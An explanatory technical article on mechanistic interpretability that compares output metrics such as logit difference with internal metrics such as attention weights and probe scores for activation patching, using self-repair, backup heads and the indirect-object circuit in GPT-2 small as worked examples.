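# Attention patterns and probe projections as internal metrics for locating circuits in language models

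## Circuits, patching and output metrics

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input. For language models, a common aim is to find the circuit for a task, meaning the model components that carry out the task and the connections between them. Researchers mostly look for circuits by changing an activation while the model runs and measuring the effect on some metric. This is usually an output metric, computed from the model's final predictions. It can also be an internal metric, computed from activations partway through the model, such as how strongly one component attends to a chosen word. The choice of metric affects which components the experiment identifies.

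The circuit found for a task is often one of several adequate ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They ran the same automated search three times on the same kind of input in Pythia models, a family of open language models, and between 27% and 79% of the connections appeared in only one or two of the three results. The different circuits still did much the same computation.

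### The parts of a language model

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the subsequent computation in terms of the residual stream, which at each token position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. The residual stream does no processing of its own. Layers communicate through it by reading from it with a linear map and adding their outputs to it.

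A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j is their attention score. A softmax over position i and all the positions before it converts the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

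A head's value and output matrices together make one linear map, the OV map, from what the head attends to into what it writes. Elhage and colleagues point out that this map is separable from the queries and keys, which determine where the head takes information from. An attention weight therefore doesn't measure what the head does with that information.

The other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector that it adds to the stream. The entries in the middle are the layer's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

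A linear probe is a separate classifier that a researcher fits to a trained model's activations to read a property from them. To build one for "this landmark is in Italy", the researcher runs the model on many landmark prompts, saves the residual stream at one layer and position, labels each saved vector yes or no, and fits a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. The probe score for a new prompt is the projection of its activation onto that direction.

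### Patching one activation

Activation patching means overwriting an activation in one run with the same activation from a run on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One patch goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Choose one activation to test, for instance the output of a single MLP layer at the last token.
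3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but when it reaches that layer, replace the output with the saved one from the Louvre run. Everything later in the model computes as normal from the altered value.
4. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the unpatched Colosseum run.

Researchers then repeat the patch for every layer, head or position. If one patch raises the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome" and the others barely change it, the activation patched in that run carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

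The patched activation carried information about the landmark rather than, say, the language of the text, because both prompts are in English and the patch changes only what differs between them. This control is the main attraction of the method. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate where the model represents the language, and that a pair ending in "the city of" and "the country of" would locate what decides which attribute the model recalls. The control also means that the method misses components that matter for the task but behave identically on both prompts.

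The interpretation of a patching result also depends on the direction of the patch. Here the Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt, since its answer is the one under study, and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. The run above is an example of noising, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. If this weakens the "Rome" answer, the clean activation was necessary for that answer. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If this brings back "Rome", the activation was sufficient to restore the answer.

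These two tests can disagree about the same component. Suppose a late component C fires only if earlier components A and B both supply the right signal. Noising either one breaks C, but denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted. If instead either signal is enough for C, denoising A alone restores the answer, while noising A alone does no damage because B still supplies its signal. So a null result from noising doesn't show that a component is inactive. Some models also contain backup heads that take over only when another head fails. This is a form of self-repair, in which later components make up part of the effect of a component that was removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the original component's effect was still visible but appeared much smaller than it really was.

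Denoising tests sufficiency, but when it succeeds it finds only a cross-section of the circuit. In their toy example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron's output alone restores "Prize", even though the head is also part of the circuit, because the saved neuron output already includes the effect of the head's clean output.

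Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives from a component A. Path patching changes only A's contribution to the input of one later component, C, so an effect shows that C depends on A directly. Ordinary patching can't distinguish this from A influencing C only through an intermediate component B. As with whole activations, a path is necessary if noising it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if denoising it restores the behaviour.

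Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a dataset, so it needs no second prompt. This removes the information specific to the current prompt. If the output gets worse, some of that information was necessary, but we can't tell which part, because the ablation removes the landmark, language and grammar together. The average may also be a vector that the model never produces in normal use, in which case the unnatural input causes part of the damage. For both reasons, Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching between prompts.

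### Scoring the output

All of this leaves open how to measure "suffers" and "comes back". Four output metrics are common.

- The logit difference is the model's raw score for the correct token minus its raw score for a chosen wrong token, here logit(Rome) − logit(Paris).
- The log probability is the logarithm of the probability of "Rome".
- The probability is that number without the logarithm.
- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token ranks first.

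In the table's invented example, the logit for "Paris" stays at 3, and the rest of the vocabulary together counts in the softmax as one token with a logit of 2. Each row adds 2 to the logit for "Rome", as if one more component had added the same amount.

| logit(Rome) | Logit difference | Log probability | Probability | "Rome" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3.35 | 4% | no |
| 2 | −1 | −1.55 | 21% | no |
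| 4 | 1 | −0.41 | 67% | yes |
| 6 | 3 | −0.07 | 94% | yes |
| 8 | 5 | −0.01 | 99% | yes |

Only the metric in the second column gives four identical pushes equal credit. Probability depends exponentially on the logits, so the second push raises it by about 45 percentage points and the last by about 5. Log probability does better when "Rome" is unlikely, but it barely changes once "Rome" is the clear favourite. It also can't distinguish a component that favours "Rome" from one that favours every city. Accuracy credits only the push that makes the answer correct. It is therefore a poor guide for an exploratory search, where many components each contribute a little, but a reasonable final check on a finished circuit, because the aim is ultimately to get the answer right.

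The logit difference has a different weakness. It can rise just because the wrong answer's logit fell. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) normalizes patching results as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a patch that broke the model and set every logit to zero would give a difference of 0 and a score of 0.5, as if it had restored half the behaviour.

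Milder versions occur in practice. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes patching from an Eiffel Tower prompt into a Colosseum prompt, with the Paris logit minus the Rome logit as the score. Two positions mattered, the third and fourth tokens of the landmark's name. He guesses that the model recognises one landmark at the third token and the other at the fourth, so that one patch adds information about the Eiffel Tower while the other only removes information about the Colosseum. Both raise the score. An easy remedy is to also look at the two logits separately.

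### Why the logit difference won

Despite that flaw, the logit difference became the usual choice, mostly because of its mathematical properties. Subtracting two log probabilities cancels the softmax's normalising term, so the logit difference equals the log-probability difference and can be read as relative confidence. Anything that raises both answers' logits equally also cancels. Each logit is a dot product with the final residual stream, which is a sum of component outputs, so the difference splits into one contribution per component, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. A head can easily add 1 to a logit difference, but it can't easily add 20 percentage points to a probability because its effect there depends on everything else in the run.

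Zhang and Nanda's experiments also show that the choice of output metric can affect which heads patching detects. They studied indirect object identification, the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the known circuit for this task includes name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and two negative heads, which make that name less likely. They counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They detected both negative heads when they measured logit difference, but when they measured probability they detected only head 7 of layer 10 and missed head 10 of layer 11.

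The probability metric missed one of the two negative heads because the correct name's probability had little room to fall. It averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run and can't go below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones lowered the starting probability of the original answer to 0.0005, and the metric then found neither negative head, while logit difference still found both.

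The choice of metric can also change where a computation appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda re-examined a 2022 hypothesis by Meng and colleagues that models recall facts at the last token of the subject's name. They patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and compared the total effect at that token with the total effect at the middle tokens of the name. The ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference, so the hypothesis looks well supported under the first metric and rather shaky under the second. In general, they recommend logit difference and advise against probability.

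Later work has largely followed this approach, with adjustments where the answer isn't a single token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the first token of a longer answer, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses a difference of probabilities instead. The second paper also tried the KL divergence, which compares the whole output distribution with the original one and so doesn't require choosing a wrong answer. On one Pythia model, rounding turned some probabilities into zeros, which made the divergence infinite.

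### Metrics from inside the model

The metrics so far are all computed from the model's output, but step 4 of the patching procedure only requires a number, which can also come from an internal activation. Zhang and Nanda examined attention weights to find out why corrupting a prompt with random noise gave different results from swapping a name. On clean prompts, the name-mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other, which suggested that the noise had disrupted the heads' mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda used these weights to explain their patching results afterward, not as the metric for the experiment.

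In a short passage of their section on metrics, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that one could use a name-mover head's attention to the indirect object as the metric, to identify the smaller circuit that controls that head. They also suggest the activation of a key neuron or of a sparse feature (a direction that a separately trained network has learned from the activations and that is active on few inputs), and the projection onto a probe, for which they cite a 2023 study of how a model recalls athletes' sports. The passage includes no experiment comparing these with output metrics. They advise computing many metrics, since each takes little computation compared with running the model, and treating agreement among them as stronger evidence than any single metric. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

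## When to measure inside the model

An internal metric is a function m that takes the activations at a chosen layer and token position and returns a single number, such as an attention weight, a neuron's activation or a probe score. The effect of a component c is then

effect(c) = m(patched run) − m(unpatched run),

where both runs use the same prompt and the researcher changes only c's activation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call this kind of difference the total effect of one variable on another. They apply it to an output logit, but their definition works equally well for a variable in the middle of the network.

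A transformer computes its layers in order, and attention reaches only the current position and earlier ones. Changing a component can therefore change a metric only if the component is upstream of the point where the metric is measured. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, measuring in the residual stream after layer 8 reduces the search from 1,024 heads to 256, and each patched run can stop at layer 8. The other 768 heads score exactly zero because of the architecture, so their scores aren't evidence that they are unimportant.

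The experiment finds a subcircuit that ends at the measured point. It does not show what later layers do with the activation there. If they ignore it, the scores still correctly describe what produces the activation, but they do not help explain the model's answer.

### Reasons to choose an internal metric

The simplest reason to measure inside the model is that earlier experiments have already found an important component and the researcher wants to know what controls it. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest such a metric for the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. If a researcher patches earlier heads and measures the logit difference, each score combines the effect through one name mover with the effects through the other name movers and the negative heads, which push the other way. Path patching into a single name mover isolates the route, but the effect must still pass through everything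 after that head. Using the head's attention to the correct name as the metric m avoids both problems. The researcher must already know that the head matters to the output and that the patches affect it by changing where it attends. If a patch instead changes the value vector at the name, the head's output changes while m stays the same.

An internal metric is also useful when the model represents a property that the next token doesn't express. By the last token of "The Colosseum", a model may already have retrieved the country, but the next word is probably "is", so the logits there provide little evidence of the retrieval. If the researcher extends the prompt so that the next word should be the country, the output score also depends on the heads that move the fact to the final position and on whatever selects the country from among other facts. A probe at "Colosseum" measures only the retrieval.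 The researcher needs a probe that is accurate on the experiment's prompts and some evidence that later layers use what it measures, since a model could represent that a quotation is toxic without this affecting its next word.

Sometimes the researcher only wants to study the early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects on the answer's logit, although these layers had almost no direct effect (the amount a component itself adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed). The output is then a poor guide to what an early layer computes, because removing the layer disrupts many later computations at once. A metric at the end of the early layers avoids this problem, but the choice of endpoint is arbitrary unless the researcher already knows of an intermediate result there that later layers depend on.

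The remaining reason to measure inside the model is that the effect may be hidden at the output. If the output probability is saturated, switching to the logit difference usually solves the problem, and is a better choice than an attention weight, which can also saturate. Self-repair is harder to avoid because it changes the logits themselves. An internal metric can avoid it only if the researcher knows roughly where the repair happens and measures before that point.

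### How much self-repair hides

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the top answer's logit with the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. It should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer can also break later components that rely on it.

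To find out why, they recorded what every later layer contributed before and after an ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also compensated. These layers normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The relationship between the direct effect and the compensation was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, caused the compensation, but this model was trained without it.

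The 70% isn't a general correction factor. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Measurements on Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of its training data, and on several other models found self-repair on average for many heads, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

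Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from other heads or neurons. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as only a rough indication. The division doesn't affect a probe score taken from the residual stream before it. To limit repair while still measuring the output, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor fixed, or patching paths instead of whole components.

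Ablation can miss most of a mechanism's effect when other components compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

They also tested a way to find such backups by ablating each candidate head once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. An internal metric measured at the name movers can show the full effect of a patch on them, but it can't identify the backups, so it doesn't replace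 the second ablation.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of repair in the larger GPT-2 XL after ten heads were ablated. Changes in the contributions of other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51 logits of this, not counting heads that specialise in suppressing copied tokens. The paper also reports repair in Pythia-410M when the heads stayed active and only the precision of their weights was reduced to 4 bits, so repair can occur without deleting a component.

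### Backup or counterweight

Some of this may not be repair. In a toy case from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to the answer's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x. The formula gives 0.7x of self-repair, although nothing has taken over the missing component's job.

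Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what usually happens. In four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false, they identified one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict and varied the strength λ of the true/false signal in them. A value of +1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 inverts it. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough, then rise. A standing counterweight should instead respond in proportion, so that the contribution of a downstream direction r follows a straight line:

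E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the altered signal, and γ_r is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten testable heads fit the same pattern, all as counterweights.

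That is good evidence for standing counterweights, but it comes from one true/false task and one well-studied circuit. The final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response examined, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. One likely reason is that swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm the way removing a head does.

The two accounts differ on which metric is misleading. If a dormant backup takes over, the original component supplied the full x in the intact model, and the output effect understates its contribution. If a counterweight was already subtracting 0.7x, the component's net contribution was 0.3x, and the output effect is correct. An internal metric taken after the component but before any backup or counterweight gives x in both cases. This correctly measures what the component writes, but in the counterweight case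 it overstates how much the answer depends on the component.

It may also be difficult to place the metric before all compensation. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers restore internal features as well as logits. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect that they do. In five of seven model families, each layer's output partly opposed the previous layer's, with a typical cosine similarity between −0.3 and −0.15 (−1 means exactly opposite directions). When the researchers removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer's output could instead point partly in the direction of the removed output, most strongly in early layers.

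They caution that such a removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and they found no systematic opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Still, a metric measured several layers after the patch may include some compensation. A direction that a probe detects after one layer may also be largely gone after the next.

### An invented example

Suppose a head gives the answer token an attention weight of 0.8 and adds 3.0 to a logit difference of 5.0. Patching an earlier component cuts the weight to 0.4. If the head still copies the same information from the answer token and gets nothing relevant from other tokens, its contribution halves to 1.5. If later heads restore 70% of the lost 1.5 logits, or 1.05, the logit difference falls by only 0.45.

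| Quantity | Unpatched | Patched | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the answer token | 0.8 | 0.4 | −50% |
| Head's contribution, in logits | 3.0 | 1.5 | −50% |
| Logit difference at the output | 5.0 | 4.55 | −9% |

A researcher who keeps only components that move the output by at least 0.5 logits will leave this one out of the circuit, even though it controls half of the head's attention to the answer. Suppose a second component also moves the output by 0.45 logits, but by a route that doesn't involve this head. The two components have the same effect on the logit difference, but the researcher can tell them apart by the head's attention to the answer, which changes by −0.4 for the first and 0 for the second.

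The attention metric would be misleading by itself, though. The right answer still leads by 4.55 logits after the patch, but a 50% drop in attention could suggest that the model can barely do the task.

### When to start with the output

If nobody has shown that a particular head, neuron or direction matters to the task, the search should begin with an output metric. Otherwise a researcher may pick a head because its attention pattern looks meaningful, trace what controls it, and find a subcircuit that the model's answer doesn't depend on.

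Self-repair makes this first search less accurate but rarely useless. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after losing a large fraction of their measured effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified, and self-repair can sometimes hide nearly all of a component's effect, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

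An output metric should also come first when the claim is about behaviour. Suppose someone claims that ablating a head stops a model from naming the right city. The claim is false if backup heads restore the answer, even if the ablation greatly changed an activation in the middle of the network.

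## Attention to a token as the metric

A head's attention to a chosen token is a natural internal metric for tasks where the model must pick which earlier word to copy. The best-studied example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used 15 templates for such sentences, filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the indirect object's logit exceeded the subject's by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of cases.

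A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the logits and identified a circuit of 26 heads that works roughly this way.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

They first looked for heads that write the answer directly. For each head, they patched only its direct path to the logits, using activations from a sentence with the same template but three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), 9.9 and 10.0, called the name movers, lowered the logit difference most. Patching 10.7 and 11.10, called the negative heads, raised it.

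Wang and colleagues then looked at the name movers' attention to find out what these heads do. From the final token, the three heads gave the indirect object an average weight of 0.59. The more attention a head gave to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They also tested copying independently of where the heads attended, by passing each name's early activation through a head's OV map and then through the unembedding. For all three name movers, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

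Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary". The key at "Mary" depends only on the words up to that point, so it can't contain the information that "John" will appear again. That leaves the query at the final token. They patched the path from each earlier head into the name movers' queries and again measured the logit difference. It dropped clearly for four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10).

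They then measured how these four heads affect attention. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four heads "S-inhibition heads" because, in the normal run, these heads reduce attention to the subject, S. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

These heads send the name movers information about which name is repeated and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of information by patching in the four heads' outputs from altered prompts. With random names in the same positions, only the position information was still correct, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the original names but the first two swapped, the position information was wrong, and the logit difference fell to −0.99. When both kinds of information were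 wrong, it fell to −3.16, and the name movers attended to "John" and copied it, so the attention weights and the output agreed in this case.

The S-inhibition heads get their information from earlier heads that act at the second "John". Two of these earlier heads attend to the first "John", and two attend to the word after it. Wang and colleagues found them by patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values.

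| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| Which heads write the answer? | Logit difference |
| What do those heads do? | Attention to each name, compared with the head's output |
| Which earlier heads set their queries? | Logit difference |
| What do those earlier heads change? | The name movers' attention to each name |
| Which heads supply the S-inhibition heads' values? | Logit difference |

Wang and colleagues therefore searched with the logit difference and used attention to interpret what they found. A search with an internal metric would use attention in the third row as well. For head 9.9, a researcher would patch each of the 108 heads in layers 0 to 8 and record how much 9.9's attention changes. A sensible metric is the attention weight on "Mary" minus the weight on "John", because the weight on "Mary" alone also falls if a patch sends the head's attention to an irrelevant word.

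With every head outside the finished circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference is still 87% of the full model's. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should make it fail more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the subject above the correct name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. The circuit is still incomplete, because a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 logits.

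### A reproduction from August 2026

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of this study to test a software framework for interpretability experiments. They patched each head's output at the final token while holding the other heads fixed. The same three name movers had the strongest effects in favour of the right answer, and the same two negative heads had the strongest against it.

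They also measured each name mover's attention to the indirect object and tested whether the S-inhibition heads affect the answer through that name mover's query. The last column gives the change in the logit difference as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

| Name mover | Mean attention to the indirect object | Effect of patching the S-inhibition heads into its query |
|---|---|---|
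| 9.9 | 0.812 | −28.9% |
| 9.6 | 0.742 | +4.9% |
| 10.0 | 0.460 | −22.8% |

The S-inhibition result holds for two of the three heads. The original experiment could easily have missed the exception because it patched into the name movers' queries together and combined their effects in a single score.

The result for head 9.6 is hard to interpret because the score is the logit difference. The S-inhibition heads may not control where 9.6 attends, or they may control it but later heads respond so strongly to the change in 9.6 that the answer ends up slightly better. Comparing 9.6's attention weights before and after the patch would help to distinguish these explanations. If the weights barely change, the S-inhibition heads don't control where 9.6 attends, and if they shift from the indirect object to the subject, later heads are compensating.

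Mean-ablating all three name movers raised the logit difference from 3.484 to 3.520, an increase of about 1%. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that this doesn't show the heads to be necessary for the answer. The result is also good evidence that GPT-2 small can do without them, at least on these prompts.

But the ablation doesn't refute the circuit. Wang and colleagues had already found that knocking out the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, which is how they discovered the backup heads. After that knockout, the negative heads opposed the right answer less, and head 10.7 even began to support it. With this much self-repair, the ablation is weak evidence of what the name movers contribute when they are present. The patching experiment is better evidence because it held the other heads fixed, so the backups couldn't respond.

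A head can attend strongly to a token without contributing much to the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their measurements describe where heads attend and how much they tend to copy, but don't show that a head copied the answer in the original run. The name "name mover" also comes from one narrow kind of sentence. Anthropic's researchers, who introduce a tool for visualising heads called HeadVis on the Transformer Circuits Thread, caution that a head can behave quite differently on a broad range of text.

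### Attention weights and attention scores

A head computes its attention weights from attention scores, and either can serve as the metric. Suppose that "Mary" and "John" are the only two tokens the head can attend to. The softmax then makes the weight on "Mary" depend only on the score gap g, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John":

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The slope of this curve is w(1 − w). It gives the change in the weight for a very small change in the gap.

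| Score gap | Weight on "Mary" | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 |

Suppose the score gap is 6 because two earlier heads each add 3 to it. Removing either head lowers the attention weight only from 0.998 to 0.953, so each looks unimportant. Removing both lowers it to 0.5, and the name mover then attends equally to both names. Measured by the score gap, each head accounts for half of the preference. Probabilities and logits at the output differ in a similar way.

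The weight is still the right metric for some questions, because it determines how much of each value vector the head passes on. If removing one of the two earlier heads leaves the weight at 0.953, the name mover's output stays almost the same. The weight measures how much of a component's contribution to the head's preference, which the score gap measures, reaches the head's output.

The score for a single token is a poor metric by itself, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the weights unchanged. The gap between two tokens' scores avoids this problem. It is also easy to compute from saved weights, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' weights, whatever the other tokens' scores are. But the gap doesn't show when attention moves to a third token. With scores of 6 for "Mary" and 0 for "John", a third token with a score of 10 would reduce the weight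 on "Mary" to 0.018 while the gap stayed at 6. It makes sense to record both the weight and the gap.

### How gradients miss causes

Saturation matters most when researchers estimate the effects of patches instead of running them. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces the separate run for each component with a linear estimate:

effect ≈ (activation from the other prompt − current activation) · gradient of the metric

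Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation in the model. This can save a great deal of computation, since a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, by the count of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*.

The estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point holds for the whole change. In the earlier two-token example, with a score gap of 6 and a patch that removes it completely, the slope at the start is 0.0025, so the estimated fall in the weight is about 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. The true fall is 0.498, more than 30 times as large. A researcher who ranks components by this estimate will probably never test the component that removes the head's entire preference.

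Running the same patch in the other direction gives an overestimate. At a gap of 0, the slope is 0.25, so the estimated rise for a patch that adds 6 to the gap is 1.5. The true rise is again 0.498. Nanda considers such overestimates much less harmful, because running the real patch on the highest-ranked components will reveal them.

Kramár and colleagues correct the underestimates in a method they call AtP\*. To estimate the effect of patching a head's query, they proceed as follows:

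1. Save the query from the run on the other prompt.
2. Combine it with the keys from the current run and recompute the softmax, which gives the attention weights the head would actually have after the patch.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

The softmax step is now exact, and only the rest of the model is approximated linearly. The correction takes more computation for keys, because changing the key at one position affects the attention of every later token, but correcting all queries and keys together still takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

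The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. On the largest model, the uncorrected method ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Patching many of these caused large changes in attention. Recomputing the softmax fixed most of the errors.

Another type of error occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, so that a small error in either estimate can hide the total effect. AtP\* reduces this problem by repeating the estimate, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero, which requires an extra backward pass for each layer.

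Saturation seems to be less of a problem for the name movers in GPT-2 small. When Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the indirect-object task, they agreed well for head outputs, queries, keys and attention patterns, but poorly for the whole residual stream. One reason may be that the average weights in the reproduction were between 0.46 and 0.81. At a weight of 0.81 the slope is still 0.15, about 60 times the slope at 0.998. However, a head may still be saturated on individual prompts even if its average weight is lower.

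The same reasoning applies if the metric is an attention weight. For a patch to that head's own query, step 2 already gives the exact effect. For a patch to an S-inhibition head, which affects the query from an earlier layer, AtP\* still uses the ordinary gradient through the name mover's softmax, so it can miss the effect. The score gap is the better metric for a gradient-based search because it is computed before this softmax. Real patches can then measure how much the best candidates change the attention weight. Nanda also expects linear estimates to be less accurate the further a component is from the point where the metric is computed, which favours internal metrics in general for such searches.

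### One head, two mechanisms

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) explains a head's attention weight by removing its causes. The method works on one prompt at a time, without a second prompt to patch from. It splits each earlier component's output into the directions that the head's query-key calculation responds to, and each pair of component and direction is a candidate cause. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them in order, starting with the largest effect and recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads found this way gives a circuit.

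An earlier version of the method used a linear substitute for the softmax and chose components and directions separately. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the new version reduces the average circuit from 205 components to 85 and from 639 connections to 154. The comparison doesn't show how much of this reduction comes from the change to the softmax alone.

Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 selects the right name differently depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final token, so 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, this signal can't identify it, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions come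 from another language model, and Franco and colleagues treat them only as suggestive.

When attention is the metric, it is safer to compute patching effects separately for each of the two orders. If head 9.9 attends to the right name for different reasons in the two orders, averaging an effect over both can make a head that matters in only one order look half as important as it is in that order.

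### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention weight gives one number for what may be several reasons to attend. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, separate these reasons by splitting the attention score. Their method, developed at Anthropic, describes the residual stream at each position as a sum of sparse features. If feature i has activity a_i and direction f_i at the query position, and feature j has activity b_j and direction g_j at the key position, the score is

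score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j) + terms for biases and reconstruction error

Here W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the double sum measures how much one query-side feature and one key-side feature together raise or lower the score. The terms add up exactly to the score, but not to the weight, because the softmax isn't linear.

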